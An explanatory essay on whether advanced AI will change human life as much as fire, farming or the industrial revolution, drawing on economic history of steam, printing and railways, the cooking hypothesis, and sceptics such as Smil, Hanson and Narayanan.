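# Why some serious thinkers doubt that advanced AI will rank with fire or agriculture

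## What is claimed for AI, and how inventions are ranked

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do what people do by thinking, such as answering questions, writing programs or planning a piece of work. Many of the people who build or study these systems expect advanced AI to change human life as much as any earlier invention. They usually compare it with the control of fire, the start of farming about 12,000 years ago, or the industrial revolution that began in eighteenth-century Britain. Some economists, computer scientists and philosophers doubt that AI will change life that much. Judging between the two sides requires knowing exactly what the believers claim and what makes one invention rank above another.

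The best-known version of the claim comes from Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, who told a town hall in 2018 that AI was "more profound than, I don't know, electricity or fire". He also warned that fire "kills people, too" and that humanity had to learn to master its dangers, as Prakash (2023) recalls in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be 'more profound'*. Pichai said much the same at Davos in January 2020, according to The Star's *Google CEO thinks AI will be more a profound change than fire* (2020), and again on American television in 2023. Burleigh (2025) quotes him in December 2025 calling AI the most profound technology humanity is ever working on, and Business Today's *Sundar Pichai's AI warning* (2026) reports that he repeated the claim in April 2026. His wording barely changed in eight years, even though the technology changed a great deal, so the claim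 is best read as a forecast of where AI is going.

Sceptical replies came at once. Computing's *Google boss Sundar Pichai claims that AI will be "more profound"* answered in 2018 that fire had let people settle colder regions and eat a wider range of foods, and that neural networks, the software behind modern AI, do not run without electricity. The remark about electricity is partly a joke, but it makes the serious point that if inventions are ranked by how much else depends on them, nothing that needs electricity can outrank it. There is no unit for measuring how profound an invention is, so people who agree on every fact about AI can still disagree about Pichai's claim.

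### Transformative AI and its levels

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or the industrial revolution. He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was about to make the risks of AI a priority, and he wanted a term for the kind of AI that would justify doing so. He chose those two revolutions because he thought they had permanently changed the nature of civilisation. He also thought both came largely from new technologies and ideas, that is, from applied human intelligence, which is what AI might supply. Since two such transitions had happened in about 10,000 years, one of them in the last 300, he saw no reason to dismiss another as impossible.

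Karnofsky added a more detailed test, which an AI system could pass in any of these ways:

- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do the work that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its wages, at roughly what people cost.
- It could itself be the main driver, for instance as a system of surveillance or as a weapon.

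The test about jobs concerns what a system is able to do. A doubter can accept that machines will one day be capable of half of all paid work and still deny that anything like the industrial revolution will follow. Much of the sceptical case depends on this difference between capability and effect. Karnofsky thought such a transformation would quite likely follow, though he granted that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other.

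His odds were modest too. He put the chance of transformative AI by 2036, within twenty years, at 10% or more, and said he was highly confident only that it was at least 1%. A person can therefore think it unlikely by that date without contradicting him.

Readers still underestimated what the term meant. Open Philanthropy later published a note explaining that talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something far smaller. The note charted six measures across recorded history: life expectancy, income per person, extreme poverty, energy use, war-making capacity and political freedom. These changed much more after the first industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

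Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish three levels of transformative AI. They call a change transformative only if it is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources. Such changes differ in breadth (how many parts of life they reach) and extremity (how large they are for their time). *Narrowly transformative* AI would permanently alter one domain, as nuclear weapons altered war. *Transformative* AI would reach most important parts of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. *Radically transformative* AI would shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky's "transformative" therefore matches their "radically transformative", which is the safer term to use.

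Economists call electricity and the combustion engine general-purpose technologies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, gave the usual criteria for such a technology: many industries use it, it has a lot of room to improve, and its improvement makes research in those industries more productive. Steam engines, electric motors and semiconductors are the standard examples. Steam and electricity both meet the criteria, but only steam has a serious claim to have set off a change of the highest rank, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave open why.

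Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also point out that no single invention clearly belongs at the top level. Historians do not agree that steam alone caused the industrial revolution. Clusters of technologies seem to have caused it, together with changes in society. Comparing AI with farming therefore means comparing one invention with a combination of technologies and social changes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone answer that AI is arguably a method that produces its own cluster, including language processing, machine vision and robotics. That is a fair answer about the technology, but it doesn't explain where the social changes would come from.

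### Printing against the steam engine

An invention's consequence could be measured by its effect on economic growth, living standards, population, energy use or social order, or by what the world would lack without it. Even farming's rank depends on the measure. It ranks near the top for its effect on social order, but it may have made the average person less comfortable for thousands of years. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky guesses that the quality of life fell noticeably when farming began, as more people came to live under intense hierarchy and even slavery.

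Printing and steam are easier to compare, because economists have measured both. Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450, and within fifty years the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. Yet Dittmar (2011) reports in *Information Technology and Economic Change* that economists have found no effect of the press on national productivity or income per person. The conventional explanation is that books were a tiny part of the economy, so even a steep fall in their price hardly changed the total. Historians have been far more impressed. John Roberts, whom Dittmar cites, judged the outcome larger than anything since the invention of writing.

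Dittmar found that cities with a press before 1500 grew 60% faster over the following century than otherwise similar cities without one. Printers might have picked towns that were already promising, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz as a check. Only a few men in Mainz knew the technology at first, and they carried it outwards, so nearby towns were more likely to get an early press. Those towns had not been growing faster beforehand. The effect held up under this check, though estimates range from 20 to 78 percentage points of extra growth. Printed textbooks of commercial arithmetic and bookkeeping were probably part of the reason, since ports gained most. But towns of the time had more deaths than births and grew by drawing people in, so other places must have lost some of what the printing cities gained. The growth of these cities therefore doesn't show that Europe as a whole became richer.

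National figures exist for steam. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used growth accounting, which divides the growth of output per worker among its sources. One source is more machinery per worker, which contributes its growth rate multiplied by the share of national income that the machinery earns. The other is technical progress, which economists usually measure by total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital. Between 1850 and 1870, British steam horsepower per worker grew by 5.2% a year and stationary engines earned about 1.2% of national income, so the added horsepower contributed roughly 0.06 percentage points of growth a year. Technical progress, which made steam power cheaper, added another 0.06. By the same method, railways added 0.26. The total of 0.38 points was steam's largest contribution in any period Crafts examined. Between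 1760 and 1800, the age of James Watt's engine, steam contributed 0.01 points a year.

Steam ranks far above the printing press when inventions are judged by energy use. It supplied 5,000 of Britain's 85,000 horsepower in 1760 and nearly all of its 9.8 million in 1907. Steam looks weaker again, at least early on, when inventions are judged by what would have been missing without them. Water power stayed competitive for decades, inventors had developed the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power, and canals had already made Manchester and Birmingham possible. Printing does little better on this test, since Gutenberg had competitors who were trying to devise their own presses.

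So steam ranks higher on energy and measured national growth, while printing has the better case on social and intellectual life. Crafts calculated that computing and telecommunications added 0.68 points a year to American labour productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, well above steam's highest figure. Part of the difference comes from how statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, and neither figure includes indirect benefits to the rest of the economy. Still, ranking inventions by their yearly contribution to growth puts the office computer of the 1980s above the steam engine. Few people would accept that ranking, which suggests that yearly growth is not quite what they mean by an invention's consequence.

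The same problem will arise with AI. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, predicts only a modest effect on growth for some time, but says that AI-based research might give people now alive several more decades of healthy life. That would change human life enormously, though national income might barely reflect it.

### Size, speed and growth

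The size of an invention's effect is separate from how soon it comes, as steam shows. Watt patented his engine in 1769, but steam did not match water power in Britain until 1830. Its strongest effect on productivity came after 1850, once engineers had learned to build reliable high-pressure engines. Crafts first estimated the lag at about 80 years, compared with about 40 for electricity in America, then raised the estimate to about 100 in the published version of the study (Crafts 2004). An economist in 1800 with perfect statistics would have found almost no effect from steam and might well have dismissed it.

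Open Philanthropy also distinguishes between when a change becomes more or less inevitable and when people feel it. It suggests that by 1810 the industrial revolution's eventual effect may already have been all but guaranteed, although most of it lay ahead. This weakens any argument that AI must be minor because the economic figures are still flat. It also makes the grand claim for AI hard to refute, since supporters can dismiss almost any disappointing result by saying the evidence may take eighty years to appear.

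Economists also distinguish between a level effect and a growth effect. If output starts at *Y* and grows at a rate *g*, after *t* years it is *Y*(1 + *g*)^*t*. A level effect multiplies this by a constant, so output rises and growth then returns to its old rate. A growth effect raises *g*. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a scenario of each type. In one, AI adds 7% to world output over ten years, after which growth returns to its historical trend of 2.07% a year. In the other, growth climbs steadily from 2.07% to 18% by 2045 and stays there.

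A 7% gain in output is worth a little over three years of ordinary growth, so the world reaches in 2036 the level it would otherwise have reached in 2039, and stays about three years ahead permanently. Output doubles about every 34 years at 2.07% annual growth, and in just over four years at 18%. A level effect can be large, and a technology that doubled output only once would be one of the great inventions. But the industrial revolution started a rise that continued, so anyone who says AI will match it in growth is predicting a growth effect.

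Even a rise in the growth rate can be gradual. The Industrial Revolution is the usual model of economic upheaval, yet it took about a century to raise British growth by less than two percentage points. In the estimates that Crafts uses, growth was 0.6% a year in 1760–80, 1.7% over the next half-century and 2.4% in 1831–73.

### What the doubters deny

Some doubters hold that AI will never rank with farming or industry. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) counts the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn among the sceptics because they hold that intelligence may be possible only in living things. Both fit this group only loosely, since Karnofsky's definition doesn't require consciousness or a human-like mind, and AI could remake the economy even if they are right. Theodore Modis, who studies how technologies grow, addresses the question more directly. He argues that anything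 under competitive pressure meets natural limits and levels off.

Another group, mostly economists, doubts the timing of AI's effects. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that over ten years AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his figures and estimated 0.7 instead. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) look further ahead, and their doubt depends on which past pattern of automation AI follows. If AI continues the pattern since 1950, growth in their model rises to only 2.5% by 2075, because the tasks people still do limit the gains from automating the others. But if the whole economy starts to automate the way the computer industry has, growth in the same model explodes around 2060.

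In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) says that AI is likely the most important technology humanity has ever developed, but also that it is in some sense simply the latest general-purpose technology. Someone can think AI is enormously important and still expect it to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, while people reorganise their work around it. Jones leaves open the possibility that AI will differ from earlier technologies because it automates intelligence itself.

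Others think nobody can tell how AI will rank. The philosopher Margaret Boden distrusted long-range prediction about AI altogether, and Acemoglu deliberately stopped his estimate at ten years. Supporters of this view sometimes overlook that if AI's distant effect is unknowable, nobody knows that it will be small.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is hard to classify. He wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Sayash Kapoor, which has made the pair probably the most cited doubters, chiefly for their argument that adoption will be slow. Yet in a keynote to AI researchers in July 2026, published as Narayanan (2026), *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said that their essay acknowledges a technology "on the scale of the industrial revolution", and added: "We're not AI skeptics." Taken at his word, he accepts the rank that Karnofsky's definition requires. He rejects the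 idea that AI's effects will arrive by a route that earlier technologies did not take, though he makes an exception for a future break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. As the British growth figures suggest, a change as large and as gradual as the industrial revolution would look fairly normal from one year to the next. Narayanan therefore doubts that AI's effects will be fast or different in kind, but citing him against the comparison with the industrial revolution misrepresents his view.

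These doubts can no longer rest on the idea that AI does not work, and the doubters who say the most about the economy accept that it is capable. Jones and Tonetti note that leading language models increasingly write code that software engineers used to write, and that specialised systems automate parts of scientific research, such as AlphaFold, which solved the problem of how proteins fold. Narayanan said in July 2026 that AI was advancing very rapidly in both software engineering and AI research, so the people who build it were among the first who had to adapt. Jones, according to Conversable Economist's account of his argument, expects AI's abilities to keep growing rapidly.

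## What fire and farming changed, and whether AI could change as much

A technology can work very well and still change human life far less than fire or farming did. Fire probably reshaped the human body, farming multiplied the number of people, and industry multiplied the energy each person uses. A doubter can argue from this history that AI, which handles information, belongs to a lower class of invention, however capable it becomes.

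### Fire and the human body

Charles Darwin thought the discovery of fire was "probably the greatest ever made by man, excepting language". Anthropologists did little with the remark until Richard Wrangham, a biologist at Harvard, proposed the cooking hypothesis. He argues that cooked food gave our ancestors more energy for less digestive work, and that over many generations their bodies came to depend on it. *Human adaptation to the control of fire* (Wrangham and Carmody, 2010) sets out the evidence.

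Much of the benefit of cooking comes from digesting more food in the small intestine, where people absorb most of the energy in starch and protein. Whatever is left feeds bacteria in the large intestine, and the body loses all the energy in the leftover protein and about half the energy in the leftover carbohydrate. Scientists long missed this loss because little undigested food leaves the body. They found it by studying ileostomy patients, whose small intestine empties through a surgical opening in the abdomen. By that measure, cooking adds 12–35% to the energy people get from starchy foods such as oats and potatoes, and 45–78% to the energy they get from egg protein.

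People also do badly without cooking. In a survey of 513 long-term raw-food eaters in Germany, about half of the women who ate only raw food had stopped menstruating. Unlike early foragers, they had blenders and could buy farmed produce all year. People who choose such a diet may differ from others in ways that a survey can't rule out, but the problem was more common among those who ate more raw food and had done so for longer. Wrangham and Carmody know of nobody who has lived on raw wild food for more than a few weeks. The human gut is also only about 60% of the expected size for a primate of our weight, and our molars are small, which fits a species that has long eaten soft, rich food.

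All of this concerns people alive now, and the main dispute is over when the dependence began. Wrangham and Carmody infer a date from fossils. Bodies can adapt to a new diet within a few thousand years, so cooking should have changed teeth and guts fairly soon after it started. They see such changes in *Homo erectus*, which appeared nearly two million years ago. It had smaller cheek teeth than its predecessors, a ribcage that suggests a smaller gut, and a brain of about 850 cubic centimetres, against about 600 in *Homo habilis*. Later species show no comparable change in teeth or gut. *Homo erectus* was also a poor climber, and Wrangham and Carmody find it hard to imagine how it slept on the ground among lions and sabre-toothed cats without a fire.

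Archaeologists have found much less evidence of fire than this early date would suggest. Wrangham (2017), in *Control of Fire in the Paleolithic*, concedes that traces are scarce before about 400,000 years ago and that no current solution to the dating problem is satisfactory. But fire leaves poor evidence, and Gowlett (2016), in *The discovery of fire by humans*, estimates that it is ten to a hundred times less likely than stone tools to show up in the early record.

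New finds have helped only partly. Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave*, tested bones from a layer in a South African cave dated to between 1.07 and 1.79 million years ago. Two separate methods showed burning in all 32 of the white and grey bones. Wildfires don't reach that far into a cave, so early humans must have brought the fire in. But the bones came from small mammals that owls had eaten and coughed up onto the cave floor, so they are good evidence of fire in the cave but not of cooking. Marin-Monfort and colleagues think people then collected fire from natural blazes and could not yet light their own. The oldest known evidence of deliberate fire-making, from Barnham in eastern England, is about 400,000 years old, according to PBS's *Humans were making fire 350,000 years earlier than previously thought, study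 finds* (2025).

Other researchers explain the fossils without cooking. *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking* argues that early fires mainly served to guard and preserve the meat of large animals, and that stone tools and a diet rich in soft fat could account for smaller jaws. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* holds that brains began to grow before anyone controlled fire. That may be true, but cooking could still have fuelled most of the growth even if it came late. In Wrangham and Carmody's figures, *Homo erectus* had come only about a third of the way to the eventual brain size of about 1,300 cubic centimetres.

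Wrangham therefore has good evidence that people now need cooked food, but much weaker evidence that the need is nearly two million years old. Gowlett takes a similar view. Our dependence on fire matters more to its rank than the date the dependence began. Fire became the only invention that people apparently need in order to count on having children. That dependence took hundreds of thousands of years to develop, and Gowlett prefers to call the discovery of fire a set of long processes rather than an event.

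### Farming and human numbers

Rough estimates put the world's population at between one and ten million when farming began, about 12,000 years ago, and at 200 to 300 million two thousand years ago. If the true figures were five million and 250 million, the population grew fiftyfold in ten thousand years. It doubled about every 1,800 years, growing by about 0.04% a year, too slowly for anyone alive at the time to notice.

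The other effects came just as slowly. Some people had settled in simple houses at 'Ain Mallaha, in what is now Israel, around 12,000 BCE, before they farmed. The first states formed in Mesopotamia in the fourth millennium BCE, more than six thousand years after farming began. Crowding brought new diseases. Measles dies out unless several hundred thousand people live in contact with one another, so it could not have lasted among scattered bands of foragers. Farming also brought the hierarchy and slavery that Karnofsky describes, and the historian Ian Morris thinks people's values shifted to match. *Fueling Value Change* (Ranalli, 2016) summarises his argument that people grew more tolerant of hierarchy when they took up farming and less tolerant once they burned fossil fuels.

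Farming also changed human bodies, though less than fire did. Wrangham and Carmody note that peoples who kept dairy animals evolved the ability to digest milk in adulthood at least twice in the last 7,000 years. Populations that have recently eaten a lot of starch carry extra copies of a gene for a starch-digesting enzyme in saliva.

### Industry and energy per person

Industry's effect is easier to measure because it shows up plainly in energy use. Morris has estimated the energy people used at each stage of history, counting food, firewood, animal feed and every other fuel. His figures describe the most developed part of the West at each date, from southwest Asia at the start to the United States at the end. He works backwards from good modern statistics, and the older figures involve a lot of guesswork. For comparison, an adult needs between 2,000 and 2,700 kilocalories of food a day.

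| Date | Kilocalories per person per day |
|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 5,000 |
| 4000 BCE | 10,000 |
| 1 CE | 31,000 |
| 1700 | 32,000 |
| 1800 | 38,000 |
| 1900 | 92,000 |
| 2000 | 230,000 |

After farming began, energy use per person took about six thousand years to double. It peaked under the early Roman Empire, fell by about a fifth, and was barely above the Roman level in 1700. Societies that ran on crops, wood and muscle seem to have reached a limit. Fossil fuels removed that limit, and energy use per person rose sixfold between 1800 and 2000, to around a hundred times the energy in a person's food.

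Some of that energy went into food. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil, in *The Modern World Can't Exist Without These Four Ingredients*, calls the synthesis of ammonia the most momentous technical advance in history. Ammonia, which factories make mostly from natural gas, is the basis of all synthetic nitrogen fertiliser. He calculates that farmers need this fertiliser to feed nearly half of the world's eight billion people at current levels. Industry has therefore changed how many people there are as well as how comfortably they live, and it did so in two centuries, while farming took millennia.

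### The argument that AI ranks lower

Smil also comes closest to arguing that AI cannot match these changes. In the same 2022 essay, he points out that until the 1970s rich countries had plentiful food, good schools and good health care without any microchips, but could not have had them without ammonia, steel, cement and plastics. He insists that no "artificial intelligence designs" will change that. Advisor Perspectives' *We're Living in a Material World* (2022) quotes him describing mobile phones as "small devices at the apex of an enormous pyramid", meaning the electrical industry. Two years later, in *Innovation with grains of salt*, Smil observed that people still make electricity, steel and cement much as they did fifty years ago. "The world of 2024 is just a version of the world of 1974," he wrote, and he did not see language models fundamentally changing society.

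Peter Norton, a historian of technology at the University of Virginia, makes the same point about dependence that Pichai's critics made in 2018. In Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Where Nvidia’s Huang Went Wrong on Thomas Edison vs. AI*, he says that electricity gave people light and power. AI is "not elemental" in this way, he argues, and is secondary to electricity because it needs a great deal of it.

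No serious author seems to have made the full case against ranking AI with fire and farming. Norton compares AI only with electricity, and Smil is mostly defending the importance of materials. But their remarks suggest an argument that can be reconstructed like this:

1. Inventions of the highest rank opened a new source of energy or food, or changed human bodies and numbers.
2. AI handles information, so it does none of these things.
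3. AI cannot run without electricity and heavy industry.
4. An invention ranks below whatever it cannot run without.

Doubters make two arguments, one about what AI does and one about what it needs. Anyone who believes AI will rank with fire or farming has to answer both, since either would be enough to rank it lower.

Fundación Bankinter's *Vaclav Smil*, an account of a webinar he gave, cites forecasts that the United States will need about 50 gigawatts of new generating capacity by 2030, largely for data centres. That is roughly the constant consumption of fifty cities of a million people each. But needing electricity doesn't settle AI's rank, because farming depended on fire too. Early farmers burned land to clear it and cooked their grain, which was poor food raw. If dependence lowered an invention's rank, inventions would mostly be ranked by age. Farming would rank below fire, industry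 below farming, and electricity below steam, since steam turbines still generate most of it. Stone tools, which go back 3.3 million years, would rank above nearly everything.

Norton makes the point better by distinguishing tools from "enablers of tools". In his cooking example, heat and water make a kitchen possible, whereas AI is more like good equipment, which adds precision and convenience. Pichai, by contrast, called AI a "very profound enabling technology" in a BBC interview reported by Gizmodo. He and Norton more or less agree that a technology is important if it enables others, but they disagree about whether AI does. Since Norton spoke in 2024, AI has come to write a good deal of the software that other tools run on, which makes his comparison with kitchen equipment harder to defend.

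Language is the obvious exception to the argument about what AI does, which depends on the idea that only energy, food or bodily change can put an invention at the top. Darwin himself placed language above fire, and Gowlett groups it with fire and stone technology as "the big three" of early human development. In *The Measure of Civilization*, Morris (2013) compares societies by their information technology as well as by their energy capture, social organisation and capacity for war.

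A doubter can reply that language evolved rather than being invented. Writing is harder to dismiss, because people did invent it, and large states and modern science are difficult to imagine without it, yet it handles information and adds no calories. The doubter may still want to leave writing out of the top rank, but needs a reason other than that it handles information, because the dispute is about whether something that handles information can rank that high. The rule also rests on only three examples, which is not many for deciding what a fourth must look like.

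### Whether AI could bring new energy or longer lives

AI might also meet the doubter's standard indirectly, by helping people find new sources of energy or new medicines. An IMF (2025) article on industrial revolutions calls AI a new "method of invention", meaning a new way of coming up with ideas. Ammonia synthesis began as an idea in a chemistry laboratory. If AI found something equally useful, it would deserve some of the credit.

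It is fair to ask how much credit AI should get for discoveries that researchers make with it. Mathematics and the research laboratory also contributed to most modern inventions, and people seldom rank them beside farming. But people do credit steam with the railways, even though railways needed many other inventions as well. AI's share of the credit probably depends on whether researchers would have made the same discoveries without it, and roughly when.

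Smil's stronger objection is that the necessary ideas often already exist. Engineers know how to make steel and ammonia using hydrogen produced with clean electricity. By his figures, the world was due to produce about 0.4 million tonnes of such hydrogen in 2024, and making all its steel and ammonia this way in 2050 would take nearly 150 million. Closing that gap means building many plants, and better designs would help only somewhat. He makes a similar point about small nuclear reactors, which face slow regulators and unwilling neighbours even though the physics is well understood. Fusion does still need new ideas, and he doubts it will supply commercial power before 2045 or 2050.

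This is good evidence that AI won't transform energy quickly, but much weaker evidence about whether AI will eventually rank with fire or farming. Even if a new energy source took until 2100 to spread, that would be very fast compared with farming, which took six thousand years to double energy use.

Medicine may be the easier way for AI to rank with fire and farming. Smil names health and long-term care as the uses of AI that most deserve scarce electricity. He dismisses the prediction by Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and former Google engineering director, that between 2029 and 2035 ageing will stop raising the yearly risk of death for people who look after themselves. But AI could fall well short of that forecast and still deliver the extra decades of healthy life that Conversable Economist thinks possible. That would change human bodies and numbers, which is enough for the top rank under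 the doubter's own rule. No such treatment exists yet, so AI has not earned the rank this way, but the possibility is a reason to leave the question open.

Some of Smil's doubts about AI don't bear on whether it will rank with fire or agriculture. In UM Today's *Conversation with a Visionary*, an interview that predates today's systems, he said that a machine would count as AI only when it could break off from a problem about proteins and decide to read some poetry, which he did not expect in anybody's lifetime. But a machine could solve the protein problem without having any interest in poetry.

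### What would disappear without each invention

Smil compares microchips with ammonia using what might be called the removal test, which ranks inventions by what the world would lose without them. The doubters' most intuitive argument rests on this test.

Without fire there would be no cooking, metals, cement or engines, and if Wrangham is right, few people could live on raw food. Without farming, the world could feed perhaps a few million foragers, so well over 99% of the people now alive would starve. Losing electricity would stop water pumps, refrigerators, hospitals and most factories, and a great many people would die before anyone could rebuild with older machines. If AI vanished tomorrow, programmers would go back to writing their own code, some research would slow, and many companies would lose money, but daily life would look much as it did in 2021.

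The test favours old inventions, so its results are less decisive than they seem. People have had thousands of years to become dependent on farming. In that time, the population has grown far beyond what foraging could support, and nearly everyone has lost the skills to forage. Much of what the test measures is this dependence, which was not there at the start. If farming had failed in its first few centuries, the few people who practised it would have returned to hunting and gathering, and they might have eaten better.

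Ammonia is a more recent example of the same thing. The first commercial plant opened in Germany in 1913. In 1920 most farmers had never used its product, and losing it would hardly have affected the world's food supply. A century later nearly half of humanity depended on it. The chemistry was essentially the same, but ammonia had risen from near the bottom of the removal test to the top.

Smil's own version is more careful. He points to a real society, the rich world before the 1970s, that lived well without microchips, rather than imagining that they suddenly vanish. But someone in 1700 could have made the same argument about coal-fired industry, since Rome had built great cities and fed an empire without it, on almost as much energy per person as Europeans used then. Although that was true of the past, the argument would have been badly wrong about the next three centuries. The fact that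 people once managed without a technology doesn't limit what it may later make possible.

A fairer comparison would take each invention at the same age. Chatbots built on large language models reached a mass public only at the end of 2022. Farming, the steam engine and synthetic ammonia would all have failed the removal test four years after they began, as would many inventions that had little lasting effect.

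## Electricity, computers and the steady growth rate

AI is too new to compare easily with earlier inventions at the same age, so economists who want to know what it will do to growth usually look at what similar inventions did once they had spread. Forecasters call these past cases a reference class. The natural class for AI is general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, the combustion engine, the computer and the internet, because AI appears to qualify as one. None of these lastingly raised the growth rate of American incomes. If AI belongs with them, it probably won't either, and then it can't match the industrial revolution's effect on growth.

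### Two per cent a year since 1870

Jones notes that average income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Incomes fell below that path in the Depression and returned to it in the recovery during the Second World War, but a line rising at 2% fits the whole period well. At the start of that period, Thomas Edison was just beginning to experiment with electric light. Americans have since adopted electric power, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, semiconductors, personal computers and the internet. Some of these made research more productive by giving scientists better instruments, yet growth stayed at about 2%.

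Jones's most striking example is computing. A desktop computer now gives its owner 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Jones blames "weak links", the tasks that computers left to people, such as deciding what to calculate. Conversable Economist remarks that someone in 1970 who knew how cheap computing would become might well have expected most workers to be obsolete by now. That person would have been badly wrong about the economy despite being right about computers, which is a good reason to be careful with similar forecasts about AI.

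Growth looks less steady over shorter periods. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports that American output per hour grew by 2.3% a year between 1947 and 2007 but has grown by only 1.6% a year since. Over sixty years, the higher rate would multiply output per hour by 3.9 and the lower rate by 2.6. ITIF suspects that growth speeds up as a general-purpose technology spreads and slows when its possibilities run out. If so, these technologies change the growth rate for decades at a time, and the changes disappear only when growth is averaged over a very long period.

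### Hanson on why AI will be slow

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, uses the same comparison to argue that AI's effects will come slowly. In the title of his Overcoming Bias post *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, "GPT" means general-purpose technology, not the language models. He recalls that in the late 1990s, enthusiasts said the internet had made the old rules of economics obsolete. Economists answered that steam, electricity and personal computers had all taken decades to pay off, because firms had to reorganise their work and make other investments to use them well. Hanson thinks the economists turned out to be basically right.

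He also counts four cycles since 1900 in which share prices and excitement about automation rose together. The first three ended around 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he expects the present one to end soon. He was an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, during the previous cycle, and says he gullibly swallowed the hype. He doesn't follow the technical details as closely now and doesn't think he needs to. For him, a big effect would be a noticeable change in economic growth or in the share of people who work.

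A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that the internet was only a new way to communicate, whereas AI would probably be a cheap substitute for human brains by the end of the decade. Hanson replied that people had predicted the same in every earlier automation boom. They had, but those predictions failed because the machines couldn't do the work, and language models now write much of the world's new software. The history of slow reorganisation is better evidence for his view than these failed predictions.

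Another reader suggested that AI could do much of the reorganising itself. Hanson answered that AI isn't remotely up to that and won't be any time soon. He may be right, but his answer relies on a judgement about what AI can do, and he had said that the big picture didn't depend on such details. If AI became good at redesigning a company's work, the main reason earlier technologies were slow would apply to it much less.

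Hanson's doubts are also narrower than his title suggests, because they concern the next few decades. In *When will computers be smarter than humans*, he guessed that AI would not match most people in every field until about 2150, which looks very late given recent progress. But he added that economic growth would then become "astronomical".

### What railways and steam added

The 2% growth rate is for the whole economy, during a period when many inventions were spreading at once. Economic historians have also estimated how much single inventions contributed, and the estimates are often surprisingly small.

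The most famous attempt to measure how much a technology adds to growth concerns American railways. Around 1960 most historians thought the country's growth had depended on them. Robert Fogel, who later won a Nobel prize, thought the evidence showed only that railways and the economy had grown together. In 1851–52 boats carried six times as much freight as trains, and by 1889 trains carried five times as much as boats. But Fogel (1962) pointed out in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* that if the two services were nearly the same, shippers would have switched to save even a few cents. How widely people use a technology is therefore a poor measure of how much richer it makes them.

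Fogel proposed to measure what he called the social saving: the extra cost of moving the same goods between the same places without railways. In symbols, it is

(*P*₀ − *P*₁) × *Q*,

where *P*₀ is the price of the best alternative, *P*₁ is the price by rail and *Q* is the quantity that railways actually carried. If a million people pay $8 for something that would otherwise cost $10, the social saving is $2 million.

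Estimates of how much railways saved depend heavily on what they are compared with. Leunig's *Social savings* (2010) reports that the social saving in 1890 would have been more than a third of national income if horse-drawn wagons had been the only alternative. But canals and rivers already linked the main markets, and railways saved only about 1% on long-distance shipments of farm produce. For local shipments, Fogel worked out where engineers could have dug another 5,000 miles of canal. He then extended his results to all freight and concluded that railways had saved at most 4.7% of national output, equal to a little over two years' progress at 2% annual growth.

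Fogel's estimate is too high in one respect, because he assumed that people would have shipped just as much at the higher price. A more realistic assumption cuts the saving on farm produce by 28%. But the estimate also leaves out several benefits, including passenger travel and the gains when cheaper transport lets other industries grow and lower their own costs. The economic historian Paul David thought this could make the true benefit ten times larger, or nearly half of national income. David gave no examples, but Leunig offers the Sears mail-order business, which had a 786-page catalogue in 1897 and could not have worked nearly as well by canal. The method also cannot measure the move from farms to factories, which Leunig thinks was in many ways more remarkable than the growth.

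Crafts used Fogel's idea to estimate steam's contribution to growth, which in his estimates was never above 0.38 percentage points a year. For instance, he measured technical progress in stationary engines after 1870 by the fall in the yearly cost of one horsepower, from £7.9 in 1870 to £4.0 in 1910, in 1900 prices. Multiplying the difference by the 9.66 million horsepower in use gives about £38 million, or 1.84% of national income. Spread over forty years, that is 0.05 points a year. Before 1870, steam added so little mainly because most of the economy hardly used it. Steam engines made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital in 1830, and even in 1870 almost half of all steam power was in mining and cotton.

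These figures leave out benefits that reached other businesses. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg's *A General Purpose Technology at Work* studies the Corliss engine, an efficient American steam engine of the later nineteenth century. Water power was cheap but tied factories to suitable rivers. Steam let them move to cities, where workers, suppliers and customers were close together. Crafts accepts that such benefits may have been important after 1850 but does not estimate them. He also does not estimate how fast Britain would have grown without steam. The people and money that went into engines would have gone into something else, so his figures may overstate the difference steam made.

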